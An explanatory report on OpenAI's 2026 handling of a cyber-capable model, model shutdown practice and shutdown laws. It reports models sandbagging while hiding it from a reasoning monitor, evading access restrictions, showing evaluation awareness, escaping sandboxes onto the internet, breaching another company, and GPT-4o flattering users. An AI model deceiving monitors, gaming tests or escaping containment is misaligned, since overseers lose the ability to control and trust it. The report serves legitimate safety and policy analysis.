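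OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and the released product also uses filters to prevent misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts designed to get past earlier models, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private firms tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and the company added protections against them before release.

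To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding test system. A model could cheat by attacking that target instead of solving the task. Sol did so in 55% of runs and Astra in none. This is encouraging because the situation resembles the July breach and OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on this particular trap, but the test covers only two planted services. In a broader test of whether a model respects warnings and access restrictions, Astra still tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a clearer caution to the system card that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

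In simulated coding work for OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

The most worrying result is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes to Astra's greater control over the reasoning it writes down. When testers told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly, but it had no evidence that Astra does so without instructions.

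AISI's tests of how well people can monitor Astra as an agent might have helped settle how much this matters in practice, but AISI had limited time before the release and couldn't complete them. OpenAI released a model that behaved better than its predecessor, Sol, in most alignment tests but was harder to check. Sol is also a modest standard, given how poorly it did on the planted target.

### What the safeguards cost

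OpenAI's best-known estimate is that monitoring adds compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing power a model uses to produce its output. Forlini describes this as an average overhead on parts of training, so it isn't a 20% increase for training as a whole. If a run spends half its compute on producing output and half on updating the model, monitoring all the output would add about 10% to the total. OpenAI notes that the figure varies a lot between workloads.

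Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, which would cost about $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The delay to OpenAI's largest training run may well have cost more than either, but the company hasn't given a figure.

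OpenAI warned that its monitors might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review what happened and let the task continue, but a task run through the API stops. A company that leaves Astra to reorganise a database overnight could find in the morning that a false alarm ended the job after an hour.

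Security workers lose the most from the new safeguards. A defender who finds a possible flaw often writes a small exploit to prove that it is real. With standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for such exploits. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders in OpenAI's trusted access programme, it completed 92%. Sol had completed only 5% for ordinary users, so the safeguards took away little help that defenders already had, and mainly kept Astra's new ability from those who hadn't passed the checks.

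The protections also made Astra refuse more biology requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that in its test the protected version refused about one in 21 harmless requests, compared with one in 100 for Sol. But it also refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66%.

The monitoring still has gaps. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each action first, so Astra can do harm before the monitor reacts. It doesn't cover one older version of OpenAI's API, and for some requests through the newer one, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

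### Release and later versions

OpenAI officially rated Astra Critical on September 1 and announced that a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations in the trusted access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

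OpenAI staged the release in two ways. It widened access to the model in steps, and it kept some cyber abilities for vetted users even after the public launch. That launch came so quickly that the first group of users can't have provided much evidence about safety. The restriction on cyber abilities did more to limit risk because it stayed in place once the public had the model.

On September 22 OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, so customers who don't need Astra's full ability can avoid its extra restrictions.

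A new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a new assessment against the Critical cyber threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of AISI's runs on Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do if they stole the model or completely bypassed its safeguards. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

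### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The six parts of a stop criterion help separate what OpenAI had fixed in advance from what it decided after it had the results.

| Part | Fixed beforehand | Decided in August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | No particular test | Benchmarks, trials by OpenAI's experts, and Irregular's tests |
| Metric and level | Two conditions in words, with no published score | That Astra's results met the threshold |
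| Action | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Which work to pause, and what the standard should be |
| Person responsible | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership accepted the safeguards as sufficient |
| Deadline | None | A public warning within a day, and the official rating 25 days later |

The written rule gave OpenAI more reason to look for this particular ability, and made it harder to release Astra first and discuss its hacking skills later. On August 7 the company had concluded only that it couldn't rule out Critical ability, but it immediately paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules.

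OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development, and some training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and rated Astra Critical four days later. By the time its promise to halt formally applied, OpenAI had already chosen the safeguards that would end the halt, so the promise did not require it to stop any work.

On a generous reading, OpenAI did the required work early. But a company that controls the date of the official rating can always finish its safeguards first, so the promised halt would never take effect. OpenAI could fix this by halting whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. That would cause more false alarms, but a short pause in training is fairly easy to reverse.

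The evidence for restarting is the weakest part of the public record. On August 18 OpenAI said it was using smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later it restarted the large run because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't publish any result that the smaller runs had to achieve, so outsiders don't know what would have kept the large run on hold.

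#### Supporters and critics

OpenAI presented the pause as evidence that it could control its own pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries. Forlini notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Because pausing is much harder than promising to pause, this supports the company's account.

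The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, says OpenAI "disclosed unusually well", including facts that didn't serve its interests. But the institute objects that OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the scale and did the assessment, so outsiders can't tell how a Critical rating compares with another company's ratings. Tests by Irregular and AISI partly address this objection because they let outsiders compare Astra with Sol, but neither organisation decided the rating.

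Others think the changes exposed how weak the earlier protections were. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted the August 18 post as an admission that OpenAI's safety rules were out of date. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its riskiest work, but conceded that it hadn't monitored every training run that used tools.

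The outside review of the breach was also narrow. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis covers that week, when many of the key events took place, but leaves out most of the two months in which the behaviour developed and OpenAI missed the warning signs. Those two months are the period most relevant to whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate.

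### Safety cases for training

On September 28 OpenAI published guidelines that would fill some of the gaps in its August decisions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration for now, because AI models can change in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

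A case would cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. In the review 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

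The veto is an improvement on the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Under the new guidelines, a head of safety who isn't convinced could stop a training run even if everyone else wanted to continue. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case and any incident, and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this would count in their performance reviews. That could make them more careful, but also more reluctant to report an incident. The guidelines reduce this danger by requiring tamper-proof records of what agents do and giving internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, enough access to check the safety case.

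If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically, without a meeting. If somebody finds a new problem that could undermine a safety case, such as a security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case. After a serious incident, the company should publish what it found.

OpenAI was already putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, but they don't settle how strong a safety case has to be. Everyone with a veto works for the company. The guidelines cover training, so they wouldn't have changed who approved Astra's release. They also came a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. IT之家 reports that the company announced another pause in training its latest models at about the same time, after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The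 new pause suggests the August requirements hadn't been enough, but it also shows OpenAI was willing to stop again.

In October, OpenAI described one kind of evidence that a safety case could use. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Such a test gives better grounds for restarting than a list of installed controls, if engineers fix the weaknesses the models find and then have them attack again.

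## How a model is stopped in practice

OpenAI had its models attack the barriers around its training systems because barriers sometimes fail. When one does, the company has to detect the failure, issue an alert, have people review it and decide whether to step in, and then stop the model by technical means. The model keeps working in the meantime. After the stop, the company has to check that it worked and apply the conditions for restarting.

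### From a signal to a decision

In their 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues list user complaints and news reports as possible ways to detect a problem, alongside repeat evaluations and automatic screening of requests and answers. They thought methods for watching a model's internal activity while it works were still at an early stage. By August 2026, OpenAI was running detectors for this activity on every fragment of text its monitored models produced. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of the task.

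An alert is useful only if someone has time to review it. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. Staff then get about 109 alerts a day, of which only nine are real. Reviewing them all at half an hour each takmore than 54 hours. If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless tasks, staff get about 19 alerts a day, and nearly half are real.

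O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading alerts by urgency, with a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering an answer and a high threshold for a shutdown. Reviewers also have to recognise alerts that are correct but harmless, for example, when the monitor flags an attack the company's security team is staging as a test.

Reviewers can also review a real problem and let the evaluation continue. On June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation.

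Someone with the authority to stop the model also has to be available at all hours. In one invented scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. By five, the security team knows there has been a hack but not who is behind it. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down, as the company's written plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to pause production. Giving more people the authority to stop a model leads to more needless stops, so the arrangement works best for stops that are easy to reverse.

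Security teams sometimes wait before stopping an intruder so they can learn the intruder's identity and goals. Waiting can be better than stopping at once when a person is misusing an account, but it makes much less sense when an agent has escaped from a test and nobody knows what it will do next.

### How much to stop

The team then has to choose a response. O'Brien and colleagues arrange the options from limits on particular users to complete removal.

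| Response | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the users | Close an account, or keep only an approved list | An attacker can take over an approved account |
| Limit the volume | Cap requests per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | One answer may be enough to do the harm |
| Limit the capabilities | Filter outputs, switch off fine-tuning, or shorten the text the model can consider at once | Harmless users lose the function too |
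| Limit the uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | The company has to know what its customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model and perhaps earlier versions, cut the power, or destroy the files | Customers' products may stop working |

Another of their scenarios shows how a milder option can fail. The weights of one company's model leak, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the filters on a second company's hosted model. The second company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but it decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

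In the scenario with the hijacked requests, the company has set an automatic limit that closes access for all but a few essential customers if users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The limit works as designed, and the team learns only by checking that the remaining customers still get strange answers to about 15% of their requests. Because the restriction wasn't enough, the team goes on to a full shutdown.

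Even a complete stop may only contain the problem. If somebody is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the company can close the account in seconds, but that doesn't stop the next user or remove a design that is already circulating. To fix the cause, the company may have to retrain the model so that it won't help anyone design such a pathogen, then test whether the retraining has created a new fault.

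The 2023 framework covers models that outsiders reach through an API. The stops that OpenAI has described in 2026 mostly concern models still in training or used only by its own staff. Stopping these models does not interrupt service to any customer, so the company can act on weaker evidence. Monitors can also now pause a single task without interrupting the rest of the service, which is more targeted than most of the measures in the table. Trusted access programmes have given companies lists of vetted customers, whom they could continue to serve in an emergency if the danger comes from everyone else.

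### The 30-minute rule and September 20

The rule OpenAI announced in August 2026 sets deadlines for the early steps. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

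The August rule reverses the burden of proof. The staff who reviewed the June 27 alert could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the August rule they would have had to establish that nothing was wrong. The rule still allows up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and that hour doesn't start until the monitoring detects something.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got out of its isolated environment and onto the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report.

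| Step | August rule | September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up a problem | About 12 minutes after the agent first got through |
| Human review | Staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false | A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later |
| Stop | Staff pause the activity if they can't | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert |

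The monitoring worked well, but the stop came about two hours later than the rule allows, assuming the alert counted as a likely violation of a critical boundary. Reaching the open internet from a sealed environment seems clearly to qualify. The run ended about two hours and 40 minutes after the agent first reached the internet.

These times don't separate the minutes staff spent deciding from the minutes they spent trying to stop the run. The distinction matters because a faster switch would not speed up slow decisions. OpenAI also expected the run to stop automatically, which may have added to the delay, since people tend to act more slowly on a problem they believe a machine has already handled.

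The failure of the automatic stop is less surprising given that OpenAI had told Congress it was still building one, as Constantin (2026) reported on September 2 in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. After the incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training "this particular model" at all (quoted in Stan).

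### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once a person or a monitor decides to stop or pause a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

Stopping a job means withdrawing its permission to use the model. According to 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time, so a job can keep using a stored permission after the permission has been withdrawn. OpenAI is shortening the delay and wants the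 stop to be immediate.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with two and a half hours, but it is long enough for an agent to write a working program. At an assumed speed of 100 fragments of text a second, the agent could produce about 3,500 fragments in that time.

More unusually, if Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent or person who wanted to keep a job running would so gain nothing by disabling Control Room. On September 20, by contrast, the automatic stop didn't work and the run continued.

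Even if Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, failing closed would halt all the research it covers for about 43 minutes a month, nearly always for no good reason. Researchers who lose work this way will want an emergency bypass, but an agent with strong hacking skills might find it too.

凤凰网 reports that refusal on failure already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research and that the company is extending it to other research. The mechanism doesn't cover ChatGPT or the API, which run on a separate, more centralised system. OpenAI says that system has its own means of taking a model down and handling emergencies. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't measure how fast OpenAI could withdraw a released model.

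It also covers only one step, carrying out the decision to stop. Control Room would have saved more than two hours on September 20 if staff had decided to stop the run after five minutes and then struggled to do it, but very little if they spent most of the time deciding. Harm may also continue after a model's output ends, because a program the agent has already started can keep running and a password it has already sent to someone can't be retrieved. Engineers would also have to close the isolated environment and replace the exposed passwords.

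The figure comes from OpenAI, which has good reason to want a reassuring one after September. Only a real incident, or a drill that outsiders could watch, would show that the switch works when an agent is trying to get around it.

### Restarting after a halt

OpenAI has described one case in which it halted a model and later brought it back. The model could work for long periods on open-ended problems, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that its mathematical work led to the disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The same persistence caused trouble during a limited internal release. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it.

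OpenAI halted access and studied the incidents. It wrote new evaluations based on them, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and rebuilt part of its monitoring before restoring restricted access. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember also made them behave well for longer. This finding is useful because it identifies a specific cause that the company could fix and test.

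Passing evaluations based on past incidents is a sensible minimum for restarting a model. But it shows only that the model no longer makes the mistakes its developer already knows about, and the developer may have trained it on very similar situations.

The new monitor follows the whole task, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attempt to get past a safeguard. It can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue. This is efficient for minor problems, because the user knows best what the task was supposed to involve. But the user is also the person who most wants the work finished, so someone with less at stake should decide whether to continue after a serious alarm.

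O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with extensive tests that ideally involve outsiders. They point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which paused when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators then reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. AI companies have nothing similar. OpenAI's own staff both ordered and ended its pauses in 2026.

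### The GPT-4o rollback

The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is one of the best-documented withdrawals of a model already in wide use. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on April 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On May 2, OpenAI published a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

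A trial that measures whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since people generally like being flattered. OpenAI had also made the problem more likely in training by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither the ratings nor the trial could reliably distinguish flattery from quality, so a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

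OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. People had the faulty version for roughly four days, from the end of the release to the end of the rollback.

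Returning to an older version took so long because OpenAI, which could have simply stopped a research job, had to keep ChatGPT running while it moved hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI said it took the time to keep the system stable. The change to the system prompt is perhaps the more useful lesson for an emergency, because it gave OpenAI time to carry out the slower repair.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with things such as deception, reliability and personality, even when the scores looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. Those volunteers would help most if the company asked what bothered them as well as whether they liked the model. OpenAI admitted that it had treated the update as fairly minor and hadn't announced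 it in advance, and promised to explain even small updates in future.

No numerical stop criterion would have caught this fault, because nobody was measuring it. People caught it by using the model and complaining.

### Why a full shutdown is harder

With GPT-4o, OpenAI had an earlier version that it trusted. If a developer has to remove a model altogether, it faces other problems.

One obstacle is that the service is designed to keep running. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure can take down the whole system. When one centre loses power, requests normally go to another, so cutting the power to one building may only move the model's work elsewhere. Withdrawing permission centrally, as Control Room does, avoids this problem, provided that every machine running the model checks for permission.

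Some of those machines may belong to other companies. A cloud partner may hold its own copy of the weights and serve its own customers, so the developer needs the partner's cooperation to stop the model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep records of where each model runs, who can reach it and whether anyone else has the full model, and to get partners to adopt the same emergency procedures. A partner may also be able to cut off the computers if the developer's own controls fail.

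A quick withdrawal is still possible despite these obstacles. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users within hours of the government's order in June. But both models were only days old, so few customers can have depended on them yet. A model that has been sorting a hospital's referrals for a year would be much harder to switch off.

Contracts can add to the pressure to keep a model running. If a developer has promised customers that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, a three-day shutdown exceeds the allowed downtime many times over. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer doesn't bring back a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. They also want companies to work out in advance what refunds would cost. A manager who first learns the cost during an emergency may let it influence the decision to shut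 the model down.

Copied weights are the hardest case because the developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. If the developer hasn't published the model, it can usefully act only before the copy is complete. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a thief, or an agent, can send out one gigabit a second. The transfer takes about two hours and 13 minutes, so a stop that took as long as the one on September 20 would come too late. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes about 22 hours, which gives staff a realistic chance to notice and cut the connection. Theft is also a good candidate for an automatic stop, since a needless interruption does little harm and a successful theft can't be undone.

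A company can also lose track of its own copies of a model. It may have backups, test versions and versions that customers have fine-tuned, any of which could have the same fault. If the company withdraws only the publicized version, the others may stay in use.

### Fallbacks and drills

A company can more easily shut down a model if its customers have something else to use. Depending on the customer, the fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers whose work affects safety, write them into contracts, and contact those customers first when a model goes down. Other customers might only need an email and a notice on a website.

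An earlier model may share the fault, so in the scenario with the hijacked requests, the company refuses to bring back any older model until it has checked whether it could do the same. Falling back on ordinary software or people avoids this problem, but people get out of practice. A hospital that has let a model sort its referrals for two years may no longer have enough staff who remember how to do it. O'Brien and colleagues note that for a few uses, such as launching nuclear weapons, keeping AI out may be safer than relying on any fallback.

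Drills are the easiest way to test whether all this works. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on the most likely emergencies, the most harmful ones, and strange behaviour nobody has seen before. A company could start a harmless research job designed to set off the monitor at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the people on call. Timing the alert, the acknowledgment, the decision and the stop separately would show where the delay is. A drill like this might well have revealed before September 20 that the automatic stop didn't work.

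One successful drill doesn't show that a switch is reliable. Even if a switch works in ten drills out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, by the 95% standard that medical researchers apply to side effects. After 100 successes without a failure, that limit falls to about 3%. A company can easily reach 100 with automatic stops on small research jobs, because it could test them every day. It can't switch off a popular product 100 times for practice, but it could move a small share of users to the fallback for an hour, or ask a hospital to spend one quiet afternoon without the model.

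## Laws and bills on shutting models down

A company that has rehearsed shutting a model down can still decide not to do it. The law can limit that choice by requiring the company to publish its own stop criteria and follow them, to keep the technical means of shutting a model down, or to obey an official who orders a shutdown.

| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Publish and follow criteria | Keep a means of shutdown | Obey an official order |
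|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act (European Union) | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Yes, in detail only through a voluntary code | Not expressly | Yes |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Only a court's |
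| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Blocked in September 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| California's expert recommendations | Published in November 2026, not yet law | Yes, with minimum standards set by the state | Yes | Yes |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The central duty, according to a 2026 State Assembly analysis, is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for handling severe risks.

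Under SB 53, a company's framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. It must also explain how the company reviews its tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. But the law sets no threshold of its own, doesn't require staged access, and doesn't specify when a company must halt or withdraw a model.

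The words "comply with" make a company's voluntary promise a legal duty. If OpenAI promises in its published framework to halt development at the Critical level, the state can penalise it for continuing. But the state can enforce only what the company wrote, so a promise that depends on an official rating wouldn't cover OpenAI's restart of its largest training run four days before it rated Astra Critical. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

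This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to stop at a score of 50% can be caught breaking its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" measures probably can't. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so such a company may worry more about bad publicity.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state of California within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state their summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models that only their staff can use. The public can't request these summaries.

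California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53 and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but gives no official the power to stop a model.

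Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

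A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it.

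The code also mentions staged access by name. Its examples of safeguards include admitting vetted users first, widening access as monitoring data comes in, and not publishing the weights at the start. These examples are optional, so a signatory that releases a model to everyone on the first day hasn't necessarily broken the code.

The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also evaluate the model and demand new safeguards if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

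The Act mainly applies to models that a company places on the European market, so the Commission has much less power over a model before its release, such as one still in training in California.

### SB 1047 and the first full-shutdown duty

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, including altered versions. The developer would also have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would use this ability, and consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

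The bill would therefore have required both a shutdown switch and written criteria for using it, which no later American law has done. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers' models, providing a second way to stop a model if the developer's own controls failed.

Developers who publish model weights had feared that California's SB 1047 would make them responsible for shutting down copies they couldn't reach, but the shutdown requirement in the final version covered only models the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, even though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

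### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. A draft dated July 13 gives the full text.

A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a model or a product built on one, offers it to others through an API or a similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

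That annual update is necessary because cloud prices change. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. If the price fell to $1, the same training run would cost $50 million, and an equally capable model could fall outside the law.

The draft doesn't make clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. If it applies to each model separately, a new model has no earnings from the previous year to count, so Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, couldn't have been covered before 2027. Applying the test to all the models together would avoid this.

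The government could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
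- People lose control of the model, for example because it pursues an unintended goal and changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Omitting that requirement makes sense for a model that resists shutdown, because officials should be able to act before ten people die. But a coding agent that hides one trivial mistake from a monitor also causes a covered incident, and the bill relies on officials to respond proportionately.

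### Why a breach during a test may not count

The bill's exemption for testing is meant to protect useful research. Developers test models by trying to make them lie, escape and resist shutdown, and would do less of this if every success could bring a federal order. But the exemption may also cover the kind of incident that made the bill seem urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a structured test, would not appear to trigger the government's power.

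A government lawyer could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once its models had broken into another company. OpenAI's lawyer could then cite the phrase "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, and argue that a test is still a test after its containment fails. Officials probably wouldn't settle that argument quickly in an emergency.

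The bill may also not cover an unreleased model because it applies only if the company offers "such technology" to others and earns money from it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during training, which probably isn't structured testing. But nobody outside OpenAI could use that model, so the bill wouldn't apply unless officials counted it together with OpenAI's released models.

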